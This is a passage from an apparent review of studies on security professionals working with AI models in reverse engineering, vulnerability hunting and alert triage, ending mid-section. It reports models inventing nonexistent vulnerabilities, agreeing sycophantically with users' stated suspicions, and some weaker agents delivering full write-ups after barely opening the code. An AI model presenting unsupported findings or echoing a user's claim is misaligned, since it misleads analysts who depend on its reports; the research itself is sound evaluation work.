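A compiled program has usually lost the names and comments its programmers wrote, so a reverse engineer has less to check a model's explanation against than a code reviewer does. After their survey, Basque and colleagues ran an experiment with 48 of the respondents, 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. This experiment is the closest study so far to the work of a vulnerability researcher.

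### Two programs, one with a model

Each participant analysed two 26-function programs written for the study. The first, RPC, is a server holding a secret file that only the administrator can load. It derives an encryption key from the current time, which makes the key easy to guess. The second, Secrets, stores encrypted files for several users. Its command for showing a file also accepts paths into other users' folders, which exposes a hash of the administrator's key. The key depends on only two bytes, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

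Each participant analysed one of the two programs, chosen at random, with a model. For that program, the decompiler had buttons for asking the model to summarise a function, rename it or its variables, recognise a known algorithm, find vulnerabilities or explain a library call. Each button sent the model the code of the function on screen, and participants could also chat freely with the model. The default model was GPT-4o. Nobody was allowed to run the programs, and Basque and colleagues excluded one person who did.

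At the end, participants explained in writing how to obtain the secret. Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven findings and the full eight for a correct solution. The study recorded 109 hours of work, 1,517 queries to the model and 96 write-ups.

### Novices gained, experts mostly didn't

With the model, the novices' understanding rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute (about 98%, calculated from the unrounded rates) and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' rate rose slightly, but not significantly.

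A statistically significant gain among novices and a non-significant gain among experts don't establish that the two gains differ. The model may help only novices, but with 24 experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm to them.

The gap between experts and novices working without a model is also less certain than it looks. Basque and colleagues give unaided averages of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, but these exactly match the averages over all the write-ups, so they almost certainly include the aided ones. This would also explain why the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06 in one place and 0.04 in another. The real unaided gap was probably wider, since the novices seem to have gained more from the model.

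Expertise did seem to protect people from doing very badly. Of the ten participants with the lowest understanding rates when using the model, nine were novices. The ten with the highest rates were evenly split between novices and experts. Some novices evidently benefited a lot from the model, while others using the same interface understood almost nothing.

The overall change for experts was small, but six functions took them significantly more or less time with the model. Four of these implemented standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, and experts with the model worked through them at least twice as fast. The other two contained custom logic, and experts with the model took more than three times as long on them. Basque and colleagues think experts spent the time they saved on the harder code. That is plausible, but the experts may also have spent it discovering that the model's explanation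 of the custom code was poor, and viewing times are consistent with both.

A standard algorithm has a published description that the expert knows and the model can draw on, so a wrong explanation is easy to catch. The expert can check an explanation of custom code only against the code itself. Both kinds of code can contain vulnerabilities, but a researcher who has opened an unfamiliar program mostly needs help with the custom code.

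### An invented buffer overflow

Twenty of the 96 write-ups contained at least one misunderstanding, and they were evenly divided between people with and without the model. The kinds of mistake differed:

| Write-ups containing | With the model (of 48) | Without it (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Any misunderstanding | 10 | 10 |
| Something that didn't exist | 3 | 0 |
| Only wrong descriptions of real code | 7 | 10 |

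All three write-ups in the middle row reported a buffer overflow in RPC that didn't exist. All three are in the model's column, but that is weak evidence by itself, because it would happen about one time in eight even if the model made no difference. It is much more convincing that, in each case, the participant had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities and it had suggested the overflow. The three suggestions concerned three different functions.

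These are commission errors, but the paper doesn't give the number of experts among the three who made them. Its introduction states only that invented vulnerabilities harmed experts "in some cases". In an online summary from December 2025, Basque and colleagues write that experts "frequently followed the lead" when the model suggested a flaw that didn't exist. The summary also says that people chased the model's false leads in about 20% of sessions. But 20% is the paper's figure for write-ups with any misunderstanding, and half of those write-ups came from people who had no model. The published counts show three cases and don't support the claim that experts did this frequently.

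Knowing how many of the three were experts wouldn't settle much. Even if experts and novices were equally easy to mislead, there would be roughly a one in nine chance that all three were novices. Finding one expert among the three would show that experts can be misled, which few people doubt, but it would be almost no help in estimating how often.

To estimate how often participants believed the model's false alarms, we would need to know how many there were. Participants pressed the vulnerability button 34 times. If 30 of the answers described a flaw that didn't exist, participants rejected nearly all of the false alarms, but if only four did, they mostly believed them. At least one expert did reject a false alarm, and reported afterwards that the model's answer had described a use of freed memory where there was none. We can't count such cases from the write-ups, because researchers have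 no reason to write up a false lead they dropped.

The three authors spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. At about two and a half minutes per function, that is roughly six extra minutes in a session of a little over an hour, assuming those functions were of typical length. This is a short delay compared with the two days in the `write_chunk` example, but the sessions were short and left little room for a longer one. Some of the extra time may also have come before they pressed "find vulnerabilities", since someone who has stared at a function for five minutes without understanding it is likely to press that button.

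The conditions made these alarms unusually hard to dismiss. The model was given one function at a time, so it often lacked the code that would show whether the caller had already limited a length. The participants couldn't run the program, whereas a researcher at work would probably have tried to trigger the overflow and failed. If the third view is right, and errors survive where checking takes a lot of effort, then taking away the debugger should let more false alarms through. The experiment fits this prediction but doesn't test it, because nobody in the comparison had a debugger.

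### Who asks the model to find the flaw

People who used the vulnerability button more had lower understanding scores. Basque and colleagues report in their summary that the correlation was −0.35 and that no other button had a negative one. They read this as a sign that the feature harmed people's work.

Asking the model where the flaw is may have lowered participants' scores, but participants who were already struggling may also have been more likely to ask. Someone who has run out of ideas has more reason to ask than someone who already suspects the time-based key. The ten worst performers made 3.43 queries for each function they asked about, compared with 1.71 for the ten best, and they asked about large functions roughly twice as often, as one would expect from people who were stuck. Removing the button for a random half of the participants would show how much of the correlation is due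 to queries harming performance.

Participants were sceptical of the vulnerability button and rated function summaries highly, and both opinions matched the measurements. Basque and colleagues found that experts overestimated the benefit of several other features, such as the explanations of library calls. Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster. That includes at least 20 of the 24 experts, yet the experts as a group showed no significant gain. They may have been right about individual functions, because work on the standard algorithms did go faster, but their impression was a poor guide to the whole job. Of the 48 participants, 34 also felt more confident in their solution when they had used the model.

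The study provides much less evidence about the effect of assurances. The scoring shows which findings a participant missed, but not whether a reassuring summary caused them to overlook the relevant line. One expert admitted working faster and less carefully with the model, and sometimes missing important details as a result. This describes an omission error, but it is a single recollection.

### Names that point the wrong way

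With the model, experts ended up with an average of 84 names, comments and data types attached to the code, instead of 54 without it, and novices with 67 instead of 41. Better understanding was associated with the ones that participants added by hand, but not with those the model added directly.

Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about what the function does, and that automatic renaming skips this step. But people who already understand a function also find it easier to name, so the correlation doesn't show that naming helps. For 13 standard algorithms, the model's function names matched the real purpose 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people's names. For the other 37 functions, which were custom code, the figures were 57% for the model and 65% for people, a difference that could be chance.

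A wrong name in code may be worse than none. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which misleading names did more harm than single letters. *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on decompiled code. All 40 participants had done some reverse engineering, but 30 were students and only nine were working professionals. Each person answered two questions about each of four short functions. For each function, they were randomly assigned to see either the decompiler's plain output or a version with names and types from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool older than today's chat models.

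Overall, the added names made no detectable difference to how many answers were correct. In one function, though, they did clear damage. The function walks through a tree of data and calls a second function at every node. It receives the tree, the function to call and some extra information. DIRTY understood roughly what was going on but attached the last two labels to the wrong arguments. In simplified form, participants saw this:

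```c
postorder(tree234 *t, void *e, cmpfn234 cmp)
{
    ...
    ret = e(cmp, t);
}
```

The type `cmpfn234` wrongly suggests that `cmp` is the function to call. The line below it shows that the code calls `e` and only passes `cmp` along. Nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names matched the arguments to the wrong roles, while almost everyone who saw the plain output matched them correctly, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011).

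This is stronger evidence than the three invented overflows, because the participants who saw the misleading names were randomly chosen. The participants' explanations also fit this evidence. Those who answered correctly mostly described looking at how the code used each argument, while those who answered wrongly mostly relied on the names and types, which some praised as intuitive or very descriptive.

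The result counts against the view that people fail to check only when checking takes a lot of effort, because the decisive line was on the same screen and takes seconds to read. A defender of that view could reply that the participants were unpaid and anonymous, and lost nothing by being wrong. Many of them may also not have realized there was anything to check, because they had already taken the answer from the names.

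People who resisted bad names sometimes took longer to answer. In another function, DIRTY had named a variable `ret`, the usual name for a return value, though the function never returned it. Participants who saw DIRTY's version took about three and a half minutes longer to answer one question correctly. Yang, Grandel and colleagues suspect that these participants had to check every return statement, and that a wrongly labelled structure also slowed them down.

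Years of reverse engineering experience didn't predict correct answers. But the analysis pools answers given with and without DIRTY's names, so, like the experiment with ChatGPT's reviews, it doesn't test whether bad output hurts experienced people less. The study also had only nine professionals, far too few for that comparison.

The participants were also not good judges of what had helped them. They clearly preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's but performed no better with them. Across the four functions, participants who answered wrongly rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did. On one function, however, participants did better with DIRTY's version but complained that its types had hindered them.

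Unlike a summary, which a researcher can close, a misleading name stays in the code. If a model has renamed `write_chunk` to `write_chunk_checked`, she will see that assurance of a check each time she reads a function that calls it, probably long after she has forgotten that the model chose the name.

### When to ask the model

Basque and colleagues also studied when participants queried the model, by counting how many times each had entered a function by their last query about it. Those who typically made their last query during their first visit had an average understanding rate of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for all participants who used the model. Nine of the ten best performers worked this way. Basque and colleagues recommend using the model early, mainly for summaries.

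This is compatible with the advice to form one's own view before reading the model's, because the measure doesn't show whether an analyst did so. Suppose one analyst opens a function, studies it for ten minutes, writes down what she thinks it does and then asks the model once. Another asks within two seconds of opening it, reads the summary, moves on, and returns later with another question. The first counts as a first-visit user and the second doesn't, although only the first formed her own view before asking.

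The direction of cause is doubtful here too. People who understand a function straight away don't need to ask again, so those who return with a third or fourth question are often still confused, and each return adds minutes that lower their rate. The groups are also small, with 11 first-visit users according to the paper's text and 14 according to its chart.

Some participants thought that the model's suggestions improved if they first renamed a few things or added comments themselves, but Basque and colleagues found no correlation between working by hand before a query and the understanding score. This is only weak evidence against reading a function before querying the model, because renaming a variable isn't the same as forming a view of the function, and analysts may do more preparatory work on harder code.

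Reading a model's summaries early could make the rare wrong ones more harmful, even if it improves understanding on average. Suppose a model explains 95 of 100 functions correctly. Reading its summaries first saves time on those 95 but may leave the researcher with false beliefs about the other five. A score that counts correct findings per minute will mostly reflect the 95, even though the other five matter more to a vulnerability researcher if they contain the flaws.

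An early summary makes the most sense for sorting hundreds of functions. For the few that handle network data, a reverse engineer could first write one sentence about what the code checks, then request the summary. This takes a minute or two and gives her something to compare with the answer. Neither study tested this, and general experiments on deciding before seeing an answer had mixed results.

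### Commands run in 23 seconds

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of how people work with stronger models under time pressure. It followed 41 people in a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. Teams in such contests try to find hidden text by breaking into small programs, websites or encrypted files. All 17 challenges were new. The participants had an assistant based on Claude models, the best of which was Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers collected 2,299 chat messages.

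Before the contest, most participants said they preferred to fully understand code or commands from an AI before running them. During the contest, the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the user pasting back the result was 23 seconds. In the chat, users rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands. These users included people who rated their own expertise highly, though only three of the 41 qualified as experts on the study's scale.

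These figures probably exaggerate how uncritical people were. An experienced user needs only a few seconds to understand a command that lists files. Someone who read a suggestion, thought it was silly and did something else would have left no rejection in the chat. Running a command is also a kind of check, because the output comes from the program. But the assistant chooses what to check. If it has wrongly classified `write_chunk` as safe, it will suggest commands that examine other functions, and a user who runs each one within 23 seconds will collect a lot of accurate output about the wrong part of the program.

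The challenge author reviewed six of the teams' logs. Users with little security knowledge gave the assistant too little context, then kept refining an approach that couldn't work. More knowledgeable users steered it towards a workable approach by telling it their hypotheses and what they had noticed, such as a server that seemed to delay its replies on purpose. Six logs are very few, but they suggest that experts may receive fewer wrong explanations to begin with because they ask better questions, a form of protection that the other studies hardly address.

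Errors by the assistant were also more common in the chats of people with little experience of using AI for security (42%) than in those of the most experienced (17%). But Tang and colleagues measured that experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, which partly measures security skill. And if an expert steers the model towards a wrong hypothesis, a model that tends to agree may follow her.

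Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best one would have come second in the contest. Its developers then retried the five challenges it had failed, giving it occasional hints, and it solved two of them. In one, the agent had used its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a display. A human told it to read the code instead, supplied a file it couldn't download and later prompted it to look at more of the program. This shows that people can help a stuck agent, but not that they would have noticed it was stuck on their own, since the developers already knew which five attempts had failed.

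### Agents that deliver the whole write-up

The models that Basque and colleagues tested are now two generations or more behind. The two programs on which Doria and colleagues compared newer models with people in October 2026 were RPC and Secrets, again with no way to run the code. These are the average scores out of seven for the three best models and for the people in the original study:

| | RPC | Secrets |
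|---|---|---|
| Ten best-performing people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people took 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets. Some of the models may have seen the programs' source code in training, because it was already public. Even with some allowance for that, most of the original participants would now get a first account from a model better than anything they would have written themselves. With code like this, an analyst would usually be wrong to distrust the model on principle.

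Inventing findings is the error that matters most here, but both studies gave points for correct findings and deducted nothing for invented ones. A write-up with all seven findings and an imaginary buffer overflow scores the same as one with only the seven findings, so we can't tell from the table whether the newer models still invent flaws in these programs, or how often.

The weaker models failed in a way that readers could easily miss. Seventeen runs scored zero. In about 12 of them, the agent made at most two meaningful requests to the decompiler but still delivered a full write-up, with almost no evidence for its claims. Only models with freely downloadable weights did this, mostly the smaller ones, which analysts may have to use when the software is too sensitive to send to an outside company. The failure is easy to detect from the log, which lists the functions the agent opened. Even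 someone who doesn't understand the code can see that the agent never opened a function it made claims about.

Strong agents also return to functions much less often than people do. In RPC, about 86% of the best human analysts' function views were returns to a function they had already seen, compared with 8% for the three best models. Returning to a function gives an analyst a chance to notice that her first impression was wrong. An agent may not need to return, because code it has fetched usually stays in its working context, where it can reconsider it. But a person who receives the agent's finished write-up can accept an assurance about `write_chunk` without ever opening the function, whereas an analyst using a summary button at least had the function on screen when she read the model's account of it.

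## Security operations analysts working with a model

Security operations analysts sort alerts from an organisation's monitoring tools and employees, and decide which are attacks. They often work under time pressure and rarely have a quick way to check whether they decided correctly. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, add that the evidence is usually spread across several systems.

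A vulnerability researcher searches for an unknown number of flaws and can often prove one by triggering it. An analyst must give a verdict on each alert in a list, and if she closes one that was a real attack, she may not find out until the damage appears. Error rates from her job therefore won't carry over to finding flaws in code. But in both jobs a model's advice is either an alarm or an assurance, which for an analyst means a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless". Experiments with analysts can thus at least show whether a wrong assurance sways professionals who have the evidence in front of them.

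### Planted errors in Microsoft's own trial

The best evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, an agent that judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing. In the study, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 real emails. Bono randomly assigned 52 analysts to work without the agent and 56 to see its verdicts and short justifications. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspicious ones first, but didn't know that an AI was involved.

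The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each set of 25 included one phishing email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and one harmless email it had supposedly judged malicious. Each planted verdict came with a justification that fitted the email. For example, a phishing email imitating Microsoft 365 came with the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 95% of "harmless" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were correct, which was true of the emails they received.

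| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed, having seen it | Analysts who reached the same verdict without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Phishing | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

The wrong assurance raised the share of analysts who missed the phishing email from 17% to 46%. The false alarm made no statistically significant difference. The paper's abstract emphasises that analysts did not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts, but it leaves out the result for wrong assurances.

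The view that the task matters most predicts this pattern for vulnerability researchers, because they can test a claim that code is vulnerable more easily than a claim that it is safe. That difference can't explain the pattern here, since checking either verdict meant opening the same folder and examining the email. A better explanation may be that analysts concentrated on the emails the agent had flagged, since those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on phishing emails than the control group did. The contrast is also uncertain, because each analyst saw only one false alarm and the data are compatible with false alarms misleading an extra 25% of analysts.

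Wrong assurances from the agent raised the analysts' clearance rate by 29 percentage points, about as much as correct ones did (21 points). This makes an analyst's agreement less useful as a second opinion. Without the agent, analysts cleared 17% of the phishing emails in the last row and 65% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.26, so a clearance cut the odds of an attack to about a quarter of their previous value. After seeing the agent's assurance, they cleared 46% of the phishing emails and 86% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 0.53, so a clearance only halved the odds.

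Still, the analysts may have been sensible to accept the assurance. The odds that an email cleared by the agent was phishing were 1 to 19. Analysts working alone called phishing emails malicious about 2.4 times as often as harmless ones (83% against 35%), so a suspicion as reliable as the average analyst's would raise the odds to 2.4 to 19, or about an 11% chance. Bono paid analysts partly by score, with four points for a correct "malicious" and one for a correct "harmless", so calling an email malicious made sense only if the chance that it was phishing was above 20%. By this calculation, an analyst should have overruled the agent only when she had unusually strong evidence. But by the same calculation, analysts should also have tended to accept the agent's alarms, which barely moved them, so it can't fully explain what they did.

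The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts who saw the verdicts came across the one that wrongly called an email harmless somewhere in a run of 19 harmless emails, while the control group saw all the emails in random order. After a dozen harmless emails in a row, anyone might expect the next one to be harmless. A comparison with the group that saw the same order without verdicts could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono compares responses to the planted errors only with those of the control group.

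### Alerts that no person sees

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already works this way. On the original emails, analysts who reviewed only the flagged ones found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. But analysts who review a wrongly cleared email have a 46% chance of missing it, and under this policy they would miss every one. For an agent that catches 80% of phishing, Bono estimates that analysts would find 70% of it under this policy, compared with 79% for analysts working alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

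Whether it is reasonable to close alerts automatically depends on how often the system wrongly clears an attack, and that rate varies widely. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model reviewing security alerts closed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection system had caught no longer appeared in the analysts' queue at all.

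*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes the model commit to a conclusion, reviews that conclusion in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1% with the same model and access to evidence. An analyst who knows only which model her tool uses can't tell which of these error rates to expect.

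### Confident wording

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were not professional analysts. In one task, 34 people from various fields judged whether emails were phishing. In the other, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. Everyone worked on some cases alone and on others with a model, Llama 2 for the emails and GPT-4 for the traffic. Both models are very old now, but the study recorded how people responded to the models' right and wrong answers.

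With the model's help, the share of "phishing" verdicts that were correct rose from 73% to 77%, a change small enough to be chance. In the traffic task, people caught 59% of intrusions alone and 75% with the model. That improvement may partly reflect practice, because everyone did the traffic cases alone first.

People replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one in 14 phishing cases and 14 intrusion cases. They replaced a right answer with the model's wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases. They kept a wrong answer despite the model's correct advice in eight phishing cases and six intrusion cases.

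The model was seldom wrong, so three and five are better compared with the few opportunities for a harmful switch than with 14. It was wrong in about 12 of the 138 phishing exchanges and, if the paper's percentage refers to sessions, in about six of the 48 intrusion sessions. Five harmful switches out of roughly six opportunities would be a very high rate, although the numbers are tiny and the two counts may not match up exactly.

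In the phishing task, the model stated its conclusion firmly in about half of its responses, and the odds that people followed it were about 4.8 times as high when it did. But Tariq and colleagues didn't vary the wording at random, and the model probably sounded firmest about the most obvious emails, on which people would have agreed with it anyway.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) also reports that people accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily, this time in a simulated operations centre with some deliberately misleading alerts. People who encountered an error early stayed sceptical for the rest of the session, even after the system improved. But the paper also states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some people could have encountered errors earlier than others. Its description of the participants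 doesn't say how many there were, and not all of them were professional analysts, so this is weak evidence.

The type of explanation may matter more than its tone. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge alerts with four kinds of explanation. Participants were right 71% of the time when given two or three sentences of prose and 78% when told what would have changed the verdict, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The latter gives the analyst a specific fact to check. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a rating of the model's confidence and prose available on request, but this was not significantly better than the 78%.

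### Seniors and juniors

Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also writes that novices over-trusted prose explanations while professionals preferred more structured ones. The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for the two groups or report how they responded to wrong recommendations, so this isn't useful evidence that expertise protects against over-trust.

Bono planted wrong recommendations and recorded analysts' experience, but didn't break down the responses by experience. Of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdicts, 11 had less than a year's experience and 19 had more than three years. Each analyst judged only one wrong assurance from the agent, so even a gap of 30 percentage points between those two groups could be due to chance. Across the whole trial, analysts in their first year caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing, which Bono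 suggests is because juniors do more of this work day to day.

Microsoft's earlier trial of its general security assistant found improvements for both novices and professionals (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, 2024). *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, Microsoft's summary of the results for 147 experienced professionals, reports that those with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. Most of the professionals had at least five years' experience. The summary does not report how often they accepted wrong output.

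Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* reports a 44% gain in accuracy in a separate Microsoft trial with people new to the job. Novices also gained more than experts in the reverse engineering experiment, though Microsoft's results for the two groups come from different trials. Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed and Consistency* (2025) announced gains of 22% to 29% from a trial run with Dropzone AI, which sells such a system.

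Average gains like these are possible even if analysts never resist the model's errors. Suppose analysts working alone classify 75% of alerts correctly and a model classifies 90% correctly. An analyst who accepted every model verdict would improve by 15 percentage points while catching none of the model's mistakes.

In September 2025, the press reported that a model had helped some people's security decisions more than others'. The study behind the report, *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), tested 21 master's students with a background in cybersecurity on tasks such as recognising phishing and ranking passwords. Eleven worked alone and 10 used a model. The study did not compare experts with novices; the reported difference was in psychological resilience, meaning how well students said they recover from stress. Higher resilience went with higher accuracy among students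 who used a model (a correlation of 0.86). The correlation among those working alone was 0.49 and not statistically significant.

This is very weak evidence. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, and the ten students with a model had nearly identical resilience scores, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. On the hard tasks, resilience was instead more closely related to accuracy among the students working alone. Pekaric and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and don't claim that resilience caused the difference.

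No study found so far compares how senior and junior security analysts respond to deliberately wrong advice. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost exactly this comparison as future work.

### Worry about over-reliance

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked in security operations centres, including analysts, engineers and managers, and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Participants rated over-reliance highest, above hallucination (a model making things up). One security chief described the change in what they feared: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most participants wanted a person to make the important decisions.

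Their fear matches Bono's results, but it doesn't show that they would do better than Bono's analysts, because nobody in the interviews had to tell right advice from wrong. They may also have worried mainly about other people, since they thought that analysts with limited knowledge trusted models more than senior analysts did. That view is reasonable, but it is only their opinion. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output.

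One manager said checking might fade when people skip one review because the model has been working well, see nothing bad happen, and skip the next. Someone could do this while sincerely rating over-reliance as the greatest risk. Knowing that the model makes mistakes isn't enough to prevent this either, since Bono's analysts knew that about one assurance in 20 was wrong.

Figures on how much people check AI output have a similar limit. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports a survey by ISC2, a professional association, in which 63% of respondents said they spent more time reviewing and validating AI output, but that extra time may go mostly to alarms. In the same survey, 89% said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, though they could count only the errors they knew about.

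Local knowledge does help analysts catch some of a model's mistakes. One manager's model kept flagging large encrypted transfers at night as possible data theft, but the staff knew that these were scheduled backups. In a deployment described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), the model collects evidence and drafts reports, while experienced analysts make the final decision using what they know about the organisation. However, they still base that decision on evidence that the model selected.

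Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. Bono's trial partly supports this, because false alarms had little measurable effect on the analysts' verdicts. But analysts working without the agent already called about a third of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, so they would probably fail to catch many of the extra false alarms.

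## What it is worth when the model agrees with the researcher

When a researcher tells a model that she thinks the addition in `write_chunk` can wrap, and the model agrees, she may feel that a second reader has confirmed her suspicion. How much the agreement is worth depends on how often the model would also agree if she suspected an addition that cannot wrap.

Several studies from 2026 gave models the same code repeatedly and changed only the words around it. In all of them, the suggestion came before the model's answer, not as an objection afterwards.

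### The same files, described in five ways

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 497 files from open-source projects. Of these files, 247 contained a publicly documented vulnerability, and 250 were versions in which the developers had patched one. Each model judged every file under five prompts. One prompt was neutral. Two suggested that the code was flawed, either vaguely or by asserting a specific type of flaw, and two suggested in the same ways that it was safe.

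The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of the six. The last two columns show how each verdict should change the estimate of someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the file contained the documented flaw.

| Model and prompt | Vulnerable files flagged | Patched files flagged | Chance of the flaw after "vulnerable" | Chance after "safe" |
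|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral | 97.2% | 96.8% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told of a specific flaw | 98.4% | 97.6% | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told the code is safe | 3.6% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Opus 4.5, neutral | 95.7% | 88.0% | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.5, told of a specific flaw | 97.0% | 92.1% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Opus 4.5, told the code is safe | 88.8% | 71.2% | 12.2% | 4.1% |

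In the case closest to the researcher's, the prompt tells Opus 4.5 that a specific flaw is present. The model answers "vulnerable" for 97.0% of the vulnerable files and 92.1% of the patched ones, so the likelihood ratio is 97.0/92.1, or about 1.05. Its agreement therefore raises a 10% chance that the file is vulnerable (odds of 1:9) to about 10.5% (odds of 1.05:9), and a 50% chance to about 51%.

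A model's agreement that code is safe can be just as uninformative. When the prompt says the code is safe, GPT-4o-mini labels 96.4% of the vulnerable files and 98.0% of the patched ones "safe". The ratio of these rates is about 0.98, so a "safe" label lowers a 10% chance of a flaw only to 9.9%.

Both models' agreement with a stated suspicion was weak evidence, but for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini's answers mostly followed the prompt's claim. It flagged 240 of the 247 vulnerable files under neutral wording and 9 after the strong claim of safety. Opus 4.5 flagged most files whatever the prompt claimed, so its flags were very weak evidence even under the neutral prompt, and stating a suspicion could weaken them little further. A model's agreement can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence even without sycophancy.

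Opus 4.5's "safe" verdicts were more informative because they were so rare. They lowered the chance of the flaw to about 4% under all three prompts, including the one that claimed the code was safe. But these figures come from few files. When the prompt asserted a flaw, Opus 4.5 labeled only about 7 vulnerable files and 20 patched ones safe. The 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini is even less reliable, since it comes from 9 vulnerable files and 5 patched ones. Still, it makes sense that a verdict contradicting the prompt would be more informative than one agreeing with it, since a model that only repeats the prompt's claim never contradicts it.

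Patched files can still contain other bugs, and this matters a lot for Opus 4.5. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined a sample of alerts on patched files, apparently 40 per model, and found that 57.5% of Opus 4.5's pointed to real bugs unrelated to the documented one. If this share holds for all its alerts on patched files under the neutral prompt, and every patched file it cleared had no bugs, then it flagged about 76% of the files without a real bug, and an alert multiplies the odds that a file has some real bug by about 1.3. That is better, though still not much, and the lower figure is the right one for a researcher asking about one particular flaw.

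The files were also long, with a median of 707 lines, which gives a model many chances to find something to object to. A question about a single function might get a more discriminating answer.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Alexopoulos and colleagues read the justification for every correct "vulnerable" verdict. Under the neutral prompt, the share that pointed to something other than the documented flaw ranged from 46% for Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus 4.5 therefore flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files but identified the documented flaw in only about 52% of all vulnerable files. Some of the other issues may well have been real, but if a researcher asks about a wrapping addition and the model answers "yes" because of a different problem, the answer doesn't confirm her suspicion.

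The researcher can avoid this mistake by reading the explanation as well as the verdict. An explanation that names the exact flaw she suspects is probably worth more than a bare "vulnerable", but it's hard to say how much more without counting how often models describe the same flaw in files where developers have already fixed it.

When alarms on patched files were false, the model had most often overlooked a check that was in the code (40% of false alarms) or made a false statement about what the code did (39%). One example concerns the same kind of bug as `write_chunk`. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, Opus 4.5 reported an integer overflow in this expression:

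```c
(MagickSizeType) width*height
```

`MagickSizeType` is a 64-bit type. Opus 4.5's explanation depends on the program multiplying first, in a possibly smaller type, and widening the result afterwards. But in C the cast applies to `width` before the multiplication, so the product is computed in 64 bits. Someone who knows this rule can reject the alarm in seconds, but a researcher who already suspects an overflow has less reason to look for the error in an explanation that matches her suspicion.

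Having another model grade the explanation may not help much. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that has models write their reasoning about C and C++ memory bugs in a structured form, so that a program can check parts of it. Models acting as judges missed 87% of the reasoning flaws that the program found.

Sometimes the explanation is better than the verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible patches that didn't properly fix the bug. At one setting Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it named the defect. It may have decided that the faulty behaviour was outside what the bug report asked for. Someone who read only the verdict would have missed a defect that the model had described to her. (These were ordinary bugs, not security flaws.)

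### More alarms of the same quality

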